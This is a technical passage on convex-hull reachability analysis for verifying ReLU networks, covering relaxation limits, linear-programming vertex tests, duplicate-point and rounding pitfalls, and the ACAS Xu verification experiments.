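Excess in one layer can also create new excess in later layers. Suppose a second copy of the network takes 8y − 2 as input. The true input is always −2, so no neuron in the second copy changes sign, and an exact analysis would need no hull there. But the computed input range is [−2, 2], so the second copy gets its own false triangle, twice as large in each direction as the first, and its computed output range is [0, 1]. A third copy that takes 8 times this output minus 4 gets the input range [−4, 4] and the output range [0, 2]. The excess doubles with each copy while the true output stays at 0.

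The ACAS Xu results show that over-approximation in the hidden layers can change the verdict. Zago and colleagues tested the property y₀ ≤ 1500 with the over-approximating methods Ai2 and MaxSens, which covers the reachable set with boxes. Both finished and returned "violated" for all 45 networks, although the published Reluplex results include proofs for 41 of them. Taking the hull of the exact output set could not have caused these failures, because the safe set is a half-space. However, the results do not measure the effect of taking one exact hull per layer, because boxes are looser than hulls and the comparison includes no verdict for APNM.

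### Splitting the input

Splitting the input interval at s = 0 makes the computed output set exact in the two-layer example. On [0, 1], the hidden values h form the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the values k form the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the output is 0. On [−1, 0], the values h form the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1), k is always (0, 0), and the output is again 0. No neuron changes sign within either half, so each layer is affine there and maps convex sets to convex sets, to which taking the hull adds no points.

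Mao and colleagues prove a more general version. If convex polytopes cover the input set, and the exact image of each one is a convex polytope after every layer, then the hulls are exact on each piece. The smallest lower bound and largest upper bound over the pieces are then the true extremes of the network. Neurons may change sign within a piece, as long as the images stay convex.

They also call this condition necessary. It is necessary if the bounds must be exact whatever layers come next, but a particular network can have exact bounds without it. In the example above, the image after the first layer is not convex, yet the hull gives the exact range [0, 1] for h₁ alone.

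The upper bound depends on where the program cuts the interval. If a piece [−a, b] contains 0 in its interior, its computed upper bound is ab/(a + b). Cutting the interval at 0.5 leaves the piece [−1, 0.5], whose upper bound of 1/3 is too high to prove y ≤ 0.25. Cutting it into three equal parts gives 1/6 for the middle part and 0 for the other two, which proves the property. Finer cuts reduce the excess further, but only a cut at 0 removes it.

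Splitting quickly takes too much computation as the number of inputs grows. Dividing every side of a d-dimensional box into m parts gives mᵈ boxes, each of which must be run through the network separately. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, ten parts per side give 100,000 boxes. For an image of 784 pixels, even two parts per side give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

Cutting where neurons change sign puts the cuts where they are needed. In the first layer, each neuron's boundary is one hyperplane in the input space. By a standard formula, n hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most

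C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. For fifty neurons and five inputs, the limit is 2,369,936 regions. That is far below the 2⁵⁰ conceivable sign patterns, about 1.1 quadrillion, but it covers only the first layer, and each later layer can divide the regions again. If a layer has at least as many inputs as neurons, all 2ⁿ sign patterns can occur.

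### The hull of the outputs and the hull of the graph

Vertex methods such as APNM store the hull of a layer's output set, {f(x) : x in X}. Many other methods compute a convex set that contains the layer's graph, which is the set of all pairs (x, f(x)). The hull of the graph keeps part of the relation between inputs and outputs, which the hull of the output set discards.

For a single neuron y = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], the difference y − x is 0 when x is positive and −x when x is negative, so its true range is [0, 1]. A program that stores only the input range [−1, 1] and the output range [0, 1] has to treat x and y as independent, which gives [−1, 2] for y − x. The convex hull of the graph is the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), where y − x equals 1, 0 and 0, so the hull gives the exact range.

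In a plain feedforward network, this advantage disappears if the property concerns only the final output. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, and dropping the input coordinates from the hull of the graph leaves exactly the hull of the output set. In the two-layer example, the hull of all triples (s, h₁, h₂) contains (0, 0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), so storing s as well does not remove the false point.

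The relation does matter if the property compares outputs with inputs, or if a later layer reuses an earlier value. Recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence and carry a hidden state from one step to the next, reuse values in this way. Each update combines the state from the previous time step with the state from the previous layer, and both depend on the same initial state. A program that stored these states as two separate sets would also combine values from different initial states.

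To avoid this, Zhang and Xu (2026) compute "state-pair sets" in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes*. These sets pair each initial state with the state it leads to after a given number of steps. Restricting the initial states to a chosen set gives the states reachable from it, while restricting the later states to a target set gives the initial states that lead there.

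The sets are hybrid zonotopes, which are defined by linear equations in continuous variables between −1 and 1 and binary variables equal to −1 or 1. The binary variables let hybrid zonotopes represent non-convex sets exactly. Each unstable neuron (one whose input takes both positive and negative values) adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations.

Letting the binary variable take any value from −1 to 1 replaces the neuron's graph with its convex hull. For an input range [α, β] with α < 0 < β, the graph is two line segments and the hull is a triangle of area −αβ/2. Zhang and Xu rank the unstable neurons of all layers and time steps by this area, keep a chosen number of the highest-ranked exact, and use triangles for the rest. Keeping more neurons exact never enlarges the computed set, and keeping all of them exact removes the over-approximation. The ranking is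 a heuristic, because a small triangle can still cause a large error if later weights magnify it.

### Limits of the best layer-by-layer relaxation

A convex relaxation replaces a network's exact behaviour with linear constraints that every true input-output pair satisfies. Mao and colleagues study P₁, the most precise relaxation that treats one layer at a time. It takes the exact hull of each layer's graph over the set computed for the previous layer, and constraints from later layers cannot shrink the sets computed for earlier ones. For the output of a plain feedforward network, P₁ therefore gives the same set as taking one exact hull per layer, so APNM with a complete list of points has the same limits.

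With a single hidden layer, the bounds on each output are always exact. Mao and colleagues credit this result to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023). It also follows from the argument for convex safe sets, because the last affine map turns the hull of the hidden values into the hull of the outputs.

Deeper networks have no such guarantee:

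**Theorem (Mao, Zhang and Vechev).** Let X be any convex polytope with more than one point, and let T be any positive number. There is a ReLU network for which the lower bound from P₁ is at least T below the true minimum on X, and another for which the upper bound is at least T above the true maximum.

The proof constructs the first network explicitly. An affine map reduces X to the interval [−1, 1], and one layer computes u = (ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x)). As x increases from −1 to 1, u moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The remaining layers compute

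2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 0.5|,

where each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs. On the path that u follows, this expression is never less than T. The hull of the path contains (1, 0.5), the midpoint of its two ends, where the expression is 0. The lower bound is therefore at most 0, while the true minimum is T. Changing the sign of the output gives the second network.

The theorem shows that bad networks exist for every input polytope, but not how large the error is for a typical trained network. A second theorem shows that for any factor T, some network has a computed range at least T times as wide as its true range. The two-layer example above is such a network for every T, because its true width is 0 and its computed width is 0.5.

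Treating several layers together does not remove the limit unless the group covers the whole network. Let Pᵣ be the relaxation that takes the hull of the graph of every r consecutive layers. For a network with L layers, P_L gives exact bounds. But for any fixed fraction α below 1, there are networks for which groups of αL layers (rounded down, with a minimum of one) still leave an error of at least T. The proof takes the network from the first theorem and inserts identity layers between its two parts until no group includes both. The result rules out a guarantee for all networks, but it is weak evidence about networks that people use, because a verifier could delete the identity layers before it starts.

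Mao and colleagues also checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. The layer-by-layer result extends to every continuous non-polynomial activation function, including the sigmoid and tanh.

### Rewriting the network and splitting less

The error depends on how a network computes its function, not only on the function. Mao and colleagues prove that, for any ReLU network f and any convex input polytope, some other ReLU network has the same outputs on that polytope and exact bounds under P₁. If f has one output, with true minimum m and maximum n, the proof appends layers that compute

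c(y) = m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This leaves every true output unchanged. The difference between the two ReLUs lies between 0 and n − m for every y, and these bounds also hold on the hull because they are linear. The construction is useless for verification because it requires m and n, the values that verification is meant to compute. In the two-layer example both are 0, so the added layers compute ReLU(y) − ReLU(y).

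The theorem does show an advantage over relaxations that handle each neuron separately. It implies that every continuous piecewise linear function has some ReLU network with exact bounds under P₁. Baader and colleagues prove that no such network exists under neuron-by-neuron relaxations for convex, monotone, piecewise linear functions of several variables.

The maximum of two inputs is a function of this type. On the square [0, 1]², one network computes it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation of the single unstable neuron allows ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to be as large as 0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the upper bound on the output is 1.5. The exact image of the whole layer, with outputs (ReLU(x₁ − x₂), x₂), is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). This image is convex, so the hull adds nothing even though the neuron's input changes sign. The two coordinates sum to at most 1 on the hull,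 so the hull gives the true maximum.

Verification with whole-layer hulls can therefore need fewer splits. Branch and bound, a common way to make a verifier complete, picks an unstable neuron, divides the problem according to the sign of its input, and repeats until the bounds on every piece are exact. Mao and colleagues show that, under the worst order of splitting, P₁ never needs more pieces than a neuron-by-neuron relaxation, provided that the latter stops only when no unstable neurons remain. For a network that computes the maximum of d inputs by repeating the two-input network, the neuron-by-neuron method needs 2ᵈ⁻¹ pieces and P₁ needs one.

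In their introduction, they call the number for P₁ strictly lower, but the proposition allows equality, for instance when no neuron is unstable. The comparison also leaves out the work on each piece, and the exact hull for a wide layer can have very many vertices.

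## Testing one point with a linear program

After ReLU, the list contains the images of all the split vertices, and some of them are not vertices of the new hull. In the plane, a drawing shows which points to delete, but a layer with fifty neurons has fifty coordinates, so the algorithm needs a test that works in any dimension.

A linear program can test whether a point lies in the convex hull of the other points, using only the points themselves. The alternative is to compute all the inequalities that describe the hull and check whether the tested point satisfies them. Fukuda (2004), in *Is there an efficient way of determining whether a given point q*, advises against this because the number of inequalities is often exponential in the dimension and the number of points.

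### The feasibility test

Let v₁, …, v_N be the listed points, each with n coordinates, and let vₖ be the one to test. Zago and colleagues search for weights λ₁, …, λ_N that satisfy

λ₁v₁ + … + λ_N v_N = vₖ,

λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1,

λₖ = 0, and λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

If such weights exist, vₖ is a convex combination of the other points and can be removed. Otherwise, it is a vertex and must be kept. Without the condition λₖ = 0, every point would count as removable, because λₖ = 1 with all other weights zero would be a solution.

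Leaving λₖ out of the program gives N − 1 variables. The program has n + 1 equations, one for each coordinate and one for the sum of the weights. For 300 points in a fifty-neuron layer, it has 299 variables and 51 equations.

Fukuda points out that a linear feasibility problem, which has no objective, is about as hard as a general linear program, in the sense that an efficient method for one gives an efficient method for the other. He recommends solving an equivalent program that has an objective and comes from the dual of the feasibility test.

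### Separating a vertex from the other points

Suppose vₖ is a weighted average of the other points. Then for any direction c, the number c·vₖ is the same weighted average of the numbers c·vᵢ, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Finding a direction with

c·vₖ > c·vᵢ for every i ≠ k

therefore proves that no weights exist.

If no such weights exist, vₖ lies outside the hull Q of the other points, and such a direction always exists. To construct it, let q be the point of Q closest to vₖ, and let c = vₖ − q. Then c is not zero, so c·vₖ = c·q + c·c > c·q. No point p of Q can have c·p > c·q, because moving a little from q towards p would then bring us closer to vₖ. Every other listed point therefore has c·vᵢ ≤ c·q < c·vₖ.

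This is a case of Farkas' lemma. As Chiarandini states it in *More on Polyhedra and Farkas Lemma*, either the system Ax = b has a solution with x ≥ 0, or some vector y satisfies yᵀA ≥ 0 and yᵀb < 0, but not both. For the feasibility test, the columns of A are the points vᵢ, each with an extra coordinate of 1, and b is vₖ with the same extra coordinate. Writing y as (−c, t) turns the second alternative into c·vᵢ ≤ t < c·vₖ.

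Dvorak and Kolmogorov (2024), in *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions*, used the proof assistant Lean 4 to formally prove several theorems of this type over any linearly ordered field, such as the rational numbers. So if all listed points have rational coordinates, either rational weights or a rational direction must exist, and a program that computes with exact fractions can always find one or the other.

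A linear program can also search for a direction c that satisfies c·vₖ > c·vᵢ for every i ≠ k. This program has only n variables, the entries of c, and one inequality for each of the N − 1 other points. Linear programs do not allow strict inequalities, but multiplying a valid c by a large enough number gives c·vₖ ≥ c·vᵢ + 1 for every i ≠ k, so the program can use this constraint instead. *Finding Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification* (Eppstein, 2021) tests points this way as part of a method for thinning out training data.

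### Maximising the margin

Fukuda's program adds a variable t for the largest product among the other points and maximises the gap:

maximise c·vₖ − t

subject to c·vᵢ ≤ t for every i ≠ k, and c·vₖ − t ≤ 1.

The last constraint is needed because doubling c and t doubles any positive gap, which would otherwise have no maximum. With it, the optimum is 1 for a vertex and 0 for a non-vertex point.

We learn more by bounding c instead. Let each entry of c lie between −1 and 1, and drop the last constraint. The optimum is then the distance from vₖ to the hull of the other points, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. It cannot be larger than this distance, because for any point q of the hull t is at least c·q, and so

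c·vₖ − t ≤ c·(vₖ − q) ≤ |vₖ₁ − q₁| + … + |vₖₙ − qₙ|.

Linear programming duality shows that the two are equal. The dual program is the feasibility test with an error vector r:

minimise |r₁| + … + |rₙ|

subject to vₖ = r + (a convex combination of the other points).

This program always has a solution, and its optimum is zero exactly when vₖ is a non-vertex point.

The difference between the two bounds matters for points that lie barely outside the convex hull of the others. Suppose the list consists of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 10⁻⁷), and we test the last point. Fukuda's program returns 1, as it does for any vertex, but only by using a direction such as (0, 10⁷). With c bounded, the optimum is 10⁻⁷, so the user can see that a small numerical error could change the answer.

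### Certificates

Both answers come with a certificate, meaning evidence that a program can check without trusting the solver. The certificate for a non-vertex point is the list of weights. The program checks that the weights are nonnegative and add up to one, and that the weighted sum of the other points equals the tested point.

At most n + 1 of the weights need to be positive, a result known as Carathéodory's theorem. Suppose more than n + 1 points have positive weights. With the extra coordinate of 1 added, they are more than n + 1 vectors in n + 1 dimensions, so there are numbers μᵢ, not all zero, with

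Σ μᵢvᵢ = 0 and Σ μᵢ = 0.

Subtracting a multiple of the μᵢ from the weights changes neither the combined point nor the sum of the weights. Some μᵢ are positive, because the μᵢ add up to zero but are not all zero. As the multiple grows from zero, some weight therefore reaches zero while the others are still nonnegative, and its point can be dropped. Repeating this step leaves at most n + 1 points.

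The simplex method gives such a short certificate automatically, because it stops at a solution with no more positive variables than equations. An interior-point method can spread the weight over many more points, so its answer may need this reduction.

For a vertex, the certificate is the direction c. The program checks that c·vₖ is larger than the product of c with every other point. Solvers usually provide c without extra computation. According to MOSEK's *Linear Optimization*, when a problem is infeasible, the commercial solver MOSEK returns the proof of infeasibility as its dual solution y. In MOSEK's sign convention for Farkas' lemma, b·y is positive, so the first n entries of y are c and the last is −t.

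Confirming that a point is a vertex involves every point on the list, whereas confirming that it is not a vertex involves at most n + 1 others. Fukuda, Gärtner and Szedlák (2014), in *Combinatorial Redundancy Detection*, find a similar imbalance for redundant inequalities. Their certificates are patterns of plus, minus and zero in a table from the simplex method. For a table with m rows and d variable columns, proving a constraint redundant takes d + 1 signs, while proving it necessary takes between m and 2m, typically many more.

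### The test on the parallelogram example

ReLU maps four of the parallelogram's nine split vertices to the origin (one corner, two crossings and the origin itself). Removing the three duplicates first leaves six distinct points. Each linear program then tests one point against the other five, so it has five weights and three equations.

| Tested point | Certificate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.4526) | c = (0, 1) gives 1.4526, and at most 0.9364 for the others | stays |
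| (0, 0) | c = (−1, −1) gives 0, and at most −0.6110 for the others | stays |
| (1.5964, 0.1023) | c = (1, 1) gives 1.6988, and at most 1.5420 for the others | stays |
| (1.5420, 0) | c = (1, −1) gives 1.5420, and at most 1.4941 for the others | stays |
| (0.6110, 0) | 0.396 of (1.5420, 0) plus 0.604 of (0, 0) | goes |
| (0, 0.9364) | 0.645 of (0, 1.4526) plus 0.355 of (0, 0) | goes |

The weights for (0.6110, 0) are unique. Its second coordinate is 0 and no listed point has a negative second coordinate, so only the origin and (1.5420, 0) can have positive weight. Carathéodory's theorem allows up to three positive weights in the plane, but two are enough for a point on an edge.

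For (1.5964, 0.1023), the margin is 1.6988 − 1.5420 = 0.1568. No direction with entries between −1 and 1 gives a larger margin, because the point's coordinates differ from those of (1.5420, 0) by 0.0545 and 0.1023, which add up to 0.1568.

### Duplicate points

Now suppose the program tests all nine mapped points against the full list and deletes those that fail only at the end. Each of the four copies of the origin is a convex combination of the other points, because another copy can take weight 1. All four therefore fail the test, and the list no longer contains the origin.

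Only the points (0, 1.4526), (1.5964, 0.1023) and (1.5420, 0) remain. They form a triangle with an area of 0.118, while the correct hull has an area of 1.238. The coordinates of every point in the triangle add up to at least 1.4526, so the program would give a false proof that the sum never falls below 1.4. But the input (−1, 1) maps to the origin, where the sum is 0.

Distinct points do not have this problem, even if their certificates depend on each other. Suppose a is the midpoint of b and v, and b is the midpoint of a and w. Each certificate uses a point that the program will also delete, but substituting the second equation into the first gives a = ⅔v + ⅓w, which does not involve b. For two copies of a vertex, the same substitution gives only a = a, which does not express a in terms of the remaining points. In general, a polytope is the hull of its vertices, so if the points are distinct,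 a program can delete all non-vertex points together.

Duplicates are common after ReLU because points that differ only in their negative coordinates have the same image. For example, every point with no positive coordinate maps to the origin.

*Parallel Redundancy Removal in lrslib with Application to Projections* (Avis and Jordan, 2024) describes the same fault for inequalities. Its example is the equation 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ = 0 with the inequalities x₁ ≥ 0 and −6 − x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 0. Adding twice the equation to the last inequality turns it into x₁ ≥ 0, so the two inequalities are duplicates on the equation's line. Each is redundant as long as the other remains. If two processors test the inequalities at the same time, they mark both as redundant, and the system loses a constraint it needs.

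They solve this by removing duplicates before the parallel tests. For inequalities, they use the equations to eliminate variables, divide each remaining row by its greatest common divisor, and sort the rows so that equal ones are next to each other. Points need only the sorting, because copies of a point have the same coordinates.

The alternative is to test one point at a time and remove each non-vertex point from the list before testing the next. This removes the first three copies of the origin but keeps the last, because no other copy is left in the list. Zago and colleagues ran only the searches for edges and crossings in parallel, so their deletion step is sequential. A sequential loop can still delete all four copies if it waits until every point has been tested before deleting any.

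A final check of every deleted point against the remaining list reveals the error, since the origin does not lie in the triangle. Software can also show how it handled duplicates. In an example in Fukuda's *Polyhedral computation FAQ*, the redundancy checker in his library cddlib marks each redundant row with 0 and each deleted duplicate with the negative of the number of the row that represents it, so a user can see that one copy remains.

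### Rounding and solver tolerance

Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic and accept a solution if its equations hold to within a small tolerance, often around 10⁻⁶, so the test can misclassify a point. Keeping a non-vertex point slows the computation in later layers but leaves the hull unchanged, whereas removing a true vertex shrinks the hull and can lead the analysis to accept a false property as proved.

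A solver's tolerance loosens the equations in the feasibility test, so the solver can find weights for a true vertex and cause it to be removed. This error is dangerous because it shrinks the hull. In the example with (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 10⁻⁷), weights of one half on the first two points miss the third by only 10⁻⁷. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would accept them, and removing the third point would reduce the triangle to a segment on which the second coordinate is always 0.

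Many small errors can add up to a large one. In a regular polygon with 10,000 vertices on a circle of radius 1, each vertex lies only about 2 × 10⁻⁷ outside the segment between its two neighbours, so the solver can accept weights for every vertex. Testing each vertex independently against the full list could then delete the entire polygon, even though no two points are duplicates.

Testing one point at a time avoids that outcome, because deleting a vertex's neighbours leaves it farther from the hull of the other remaining points. Errors can still accumulate, because the weights for a point deleted early may fall on points that the program deletes later. If each point, when deleted, lies within a distance τ of the hull of the points still on the list, then m deletions may move the hull inwards by up to mτ.

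A conservative implementation deletes a point only when the solver returns weights that pass a separate check. If the solver times out or reports numerical problems, the implementation keeps the point.

### Exact arithmetic

Rational arithmetic removes rounding errors. Every floating-point number is a fraction, and the affine maps, the crossing formula, ReLU and the simplex method need only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparisons. If the program stores every number as an exact fraction, no step needs a tolerance.

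CGAL, a C++ library for computational geometry, has a function that tests whether a point lies in the convex hull of others and uses an exact number type for its internal computations. Avis and Jordan ran all the programs in their experiments in exact arithmetic. However, Fukuda notes that the exact version of one cddlib program is much slower than the floating-point version, though the floating-point version may give a wrong answer. Exact arithmetic can also slow down in a deep network because the numerators and denominators can grow longer with every layer.

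A proof in exact arithmetic applies to the network as a mathematical function. A computer running the network rounds results, so the outputs may differ slightly from those in the proof.

### Checking the weights afterwards

A program can combine a fast solver with an exact check:

1. Solve the feasibility test in floating-point arithmetic and record which points have positive weights.
2. Solve the equations again in rational arithmetic, using only those points.
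3. Delete the tested point only if an exact solution exists and none of its weights is negative.

If the solver returns at most n + 1 positive weights, the second step is a small system of linear equations instead of a linear program. That system has no solution for the point (0.5, 10⁻⁷), because both points with positive weight have second coordinate 0. The vertex therefore stays. The check succeeds for (0.6110, 0), provided the program has set the second coordinate of the crossing (1.5420, 0) to exactly zero.

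Other points may fail the check because of earlier rounding. A point that should lie in the middle of a slanted edge can end up slightly outside the hull of the others, so it becomes a vertex of the rounded points' hull. Keeping it only adds computation time. The check cannot correct errors in the coordinates, so rounding in the affine map and the crossings must still be accounted for separately.

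### Enlarging the set by the residual

The program can also accept approximate weights and make up for the error. It sets any negative weights to zero, then divides the weights by their sum so that they give a convex combination. The residual r is the difference between the deleted point and this combination.

Suppose each deleted point is approximated by a convex combination of points on the final list, and let eⱼ be the largest absolute value of the j-th entry of the residual over all deleted points. Then the hull of the original list is contained in the hull of the final list plus a box that extends eⱼ in both directions along each coordinate j. This holds because any convex combination of the original points differs from a point of the final hull by a weighted average of residuals, which lies in the box.

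Adding the box's corners to the list of vertices would be impractical, because a box in fifty dimensions has 2⁵⁰ corners. A program can instead store the vector e separately and update it at each layer. An affine map with matrix W changes e to at most |W|e, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU does not enlarge the error, because two numbers are never further apart after ReLU than before it. The program then adds the residuals from the layer's deletions to e.

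To prove c·y ≤ d at the output, the program checks that the largest value of c·y on the list, plus the error term |c₁|e₁ + … + |cₙ|eₙ, is at most d.

This bound can grow quickly. If the absolute weights in each row of W add up to 10, six layers multiply the error by up to a million. An initial error of 10⁻⁹ could then reach 10⁻³, which matters for a limit such as the 1500 in the ACAS Xu property only if the computed maximum is very close to it. Larger weights or more layers could make the allowance too large to be useful.

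### Leaving surplus points on the list

Soundness does not require deleting the non-vertex points, because the hull is the same with or without them. But if the program keeps them, it must find the crossings in the next layer by a method that works with non-vertex points in the list.

The midpoint test for edges can fail when redundant points are kept, as the earlier example with duplicates showed. A loose tolerance can also make the test miss edges, because approximate weights can make two adjacent vertices look non-adjacent. A program that keeps doubtful points therefore shouldn't rely on this test.

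A simple alternative needs no edge test. The program cuts one coordinate at a time. For each piece, it takes every pair of listed points whose values for that coordinate have opposite signs and adds the point where the segment between them crosses zero. These pairs include every true edge that crosses zero, so no corner is missing. The extra crossing points also belong to the piece, so they do not enlarge it.

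The drawback is a longer list of points, because the program computes *ab* crossings when *a* points lie on one side of the cut and *b* on the other. For the cube [−1, 1]³, the first cut gives sixteen crossings at nine different places, but only four of those places are corners of the new pieces. Later cuts combine the surplus points with each other, so the list soon becomes too long unless the program deletes some points.

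## How the cost grows with the number of points and the width of the layer

The computation needed for a layer depends on how many points are on the list, how many linear programs the method solves for them, and how large each program is. In the algorithms of Zago and colleagues, deleting non-vertex points takes little computation compared with searching for edges. The amount of computation in both steps depends mostly on the length of the list, which can grow very quickly from one layer to the next.

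### Removal programs and edge tests

For N points with n coordinates each, the removal step solves N linear programs, each with N − 1 variables and n + 1 equations. The edge search tests every pair of vertices, for a total of N(N − 1)/2 tests. Each test has N weights, one integer variable and the same n + 1 equations, so it is at least as large as a removal program. With 323 points, the removal step solves 323 programs and the edge search runs 52,003 tests.

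Deleting one point from a list of N saves N − 1 edge tests in the next layer, and deleting a second saves N − 2 more. If an edge test takes as long as a removal program, two deletions save more time than the whole removal step takes.

The time for one program depends on the solver. In *Solving Tall Dense Linear Programs in Nearly Linear Time*, van den Brand, Lee and colleagues (2020) give a randomised algorithm for programs with many nonnegative variables and few equations, which is the form of the removal program. For N variables and m equations, its expected running time is of order

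Nm + m³,

apart from logarithmic factors. Some of these factors depend on the required accuracy, because the algorithm returns an approximate solution.

A layer with fifty neurons has m = 51, so m³ is 132,651. With 323 points, Nm is 16,473 and the cubic term dominates. With 313,286 points, as in the experiment below, Nm is about 16 million. The program has Nm coefficients, so a solver that reads all of them cannot take far fewer steps than that.

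For a long list of N points and a layer of n neurons, this bound gives about N²n steps for removal and N³n/2 for the edge search. Doubling the number of points multiplies the removal steps by four and the edge-search steps by eight. Doubling the number of neurons doubles both if the number of points stays the same, but a wider layer usually produces more points, which increases both totals much more.

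### Finding vertices and listing facets

The removal step needs only the hull's vertices, so it avoids the worst-case running time of order N^(n/2) that papers on convex hulls often give. That running time is for listing the hull's facets, and it would rule out computing them in fifty dimensions.

In two or three dimensions, as Eppstein notes, Euler's formula for polyhedra keeps the size of the whole hull within a constant factor of the number of vertices. In higher dimensions the hull can be much larger. By a standard formula, a polytope with 323 vertices in fifty dimensions can have about 1.8 × 10³⁶ facets. That is too many for any computer to list, but solving 323 linear programs is enough to find the vertices.

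*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Computing the Exact Convex Hull in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Zhuang, 2025) compares its polynomial running time with the N^(n/2) running time of Quickhull and Clarkson–Shor. This comparison mixes two tasks, because those algorithms also construct the facets, while Zhuang's method finds only the vertices. Zhuang's method solves quadratic programs that measure the distance from a point to a hull, with a worst-case bound of order N⁶. Solving one linear program per point already finds the vertices in polynomial time. For 323 points in fifty dimensions, the linear-programming bound above gives about 48 million steps in total, while 323⁶ is about 10¹⁵. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, but the gap is too large for those to matter much.

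The number of facets matters for the cutting step because one correct way to cut a polytope, the facet method, stores a matrix with a row for each facet. This matrix has at most 182 rows for a piece with 17 vertices in five dimensions, but it may be too large to store for a hull in fifty dimensions. The facet method therefore suits exact pieces better than a single hull per layer.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

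Zago and colleagues tested their exact method, EPNM, on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network has five inputs that describe the pilot's aircraft and an intruder, six hidden layers of fifty neurons each, and five outputs, one for each piece of advice to the pilot.

The check was for Property 1, which concerns a distant, slow intruder. The input box allows distances from 55,947.691 to 60,760, both angles from −π to π, speeds from 1145 to 1200 for the pilot's own aircraft, and speeds from 0 to 60 for the intruder. The property holds if the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 for every input in the box.

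Each method ran for up to 24 hours per network on a 2.2 GHz Intel Xeon E5-2630 v4 machine with 40 CPUs available. All programs were in Julia, and the competing methods came from the code library accompanying the survey by Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Approach | Result for the 45 networks |
|---|---|---|
| EPNM | exact pieces, stored as vertices | 43 "holds", 2 timeouts |
| ExactReach | exact pieces, stored as inequalities | 45 timeouts |
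| MaxSens | over-approximation by boxes | 45 "violated" |
| Ai2 | over-approximation, splitting and joining | 45 "violated" |
| Reluplex, published results | search | 41 "holds", 4 timeouts |
| Reluplex, rerun on this machine | search | 45 timeouts |
| NSVerify | mixed-integer programming | 45 timeouts |
| Duality | bounds from a dual optimisation problem | 45 "unknown" |

The experimental plan also names MIPVerify, another mixed-integer method, but the paper gives no result for it.

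EPNM clearly did better than ExactReach, which computes the same kind of set. This suggests that storing vertices helps when there are only five inputs, though the two programs also differ in other ways. The comparison with Reluplex is harder to interpret because its published runs proved the property for 41 networks and the rerun proved it for none, so the software and hardware must make a large difference. Zago and colleagues acknowledge that the published runs were faster than theirs.

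The cutting step as published can miss vertices, so the 43 results may not be proofs. A corrected version would have to process more points, which would probably make EPNM slower.

A second experiment measured EPNM's running time on one network with 1 to 32 parallel processes. Only the searches for edges and crossings ran in parallel, because the overhead outweighed the gain for the other steps. The running time fell substantially, but by less than the ideal factor, because some threads had to wait for others. The edge search, as printed, may contribute to the waiting because it gives each vertex its own thread and tests it only against vertices later in the list. With N vertices, the first thread has N − 1 tests and the last has none.

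### Counts for one network

On ACAS Xu, the exact method was faster than the approximate one, although Zago and colleagues had expected the opposite because the approximate method handles only one set per layer. They explain this result with counts from the first three layers of one network. The table below gives these counts and an estimate of the number of edge tests at the third layer.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Edge tests at layer 3 | Time at 0.1 s per test |
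|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APNM | 32 points, 1 set | 323 points, 1 set | 313,286 points, 1 set | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 155 years |
| PAPNM, groups of four | 32 points, 1 set | 580 points, 11 sets | 85,404 points, 78 sets | 47 million | 54 days |
| PAPNM, groups of two | 32 points, 1 set | 580 points, 21 sets | 21,977 points, 117 sets | 2.1 million | 57 hours |
| EPNM | 32 points, 1 set | 580 points, 42 sets | 2,502 points, 149 sets | 20,000 | 33 minutes |

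The estimates for PAPNM and EPNM assume that all sets have the same number of points. Sets of unequal size would need more tests. The two PAPNM columns appear to be swapped in the published table, since merging 42 sets in pairs gives 21 sets and merging them in fours gives 11. The table here switches them back.

The time of 0.1 seconds is an assumption, since the paper gives no running times in seconds for this comparison. It is probably too high for EPNM, whose pieces average 17 points, which keeps each linear program under 900 coefficients. It may well be too low for APNM, which has 16 million coefficients per program. Even a solver that only read each coefficient once, at ten billion coefficients per second, would need about two and a half years for all of APNM's edge tests.

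Removing non-vertex points from APNM's list takes far less time than the edge search. It requires solving 313,286 linear programs, which takes 8.7 hours at 0.1 seconds each. At the second layer, removal would take about half a minute and the edge search about an hour and a half. The edge search accounts for nearly all of the computing time, even if the removal step deletes nothing. Running the edge search on all 40 CPUs with perfect efficiency would shorten it from 155 years to about four.

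This may be why the published counts stop at the third layer and the comparison includes no verdict for APNM, though the paper doesn't give a reason.

The counts at the second layer do not quite match the printed steps. EPNM lists each of the 32 original corners once and each crossing twice, because a crossing belongs to two cells. Its total of 580 therefore implies 274 crossings, so APNM should have at most 306 points at this layer, but its count is 323. Rounding could explain the difference. If the zero coordinate of a crossing is computed as a tiny nonzero number, the program places the point in only one cell. Having 291 crossings, with 34 of them misplaced in this way, would give both totals. The neighbouring cells would then lack a corner, which would be another source of unsound results.

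### Why the single hull grows faster

Between the second layer and the third, APNM's list grew by a factor of 970 and EPNM's by a factor of 4.3. The likely reason is the number of dimensions. This fits the counts, but it is an inference because Zago and colleagues do not report the dimensions of their polytopes.

Every exact piece is the image of part of the input box under a single affine map, and Yang and colleagues store it in that form. An affine map can't increase the dimension of a set, so with five inputs each piece has at most five dimensions, however many neurons the layer has.

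The convex hull of several pieces can have a higher dimension than any of the pieces. The earlier L-shape, for example, consists of two one-dimensional segments, but its hull is a two-dimensional triangle.

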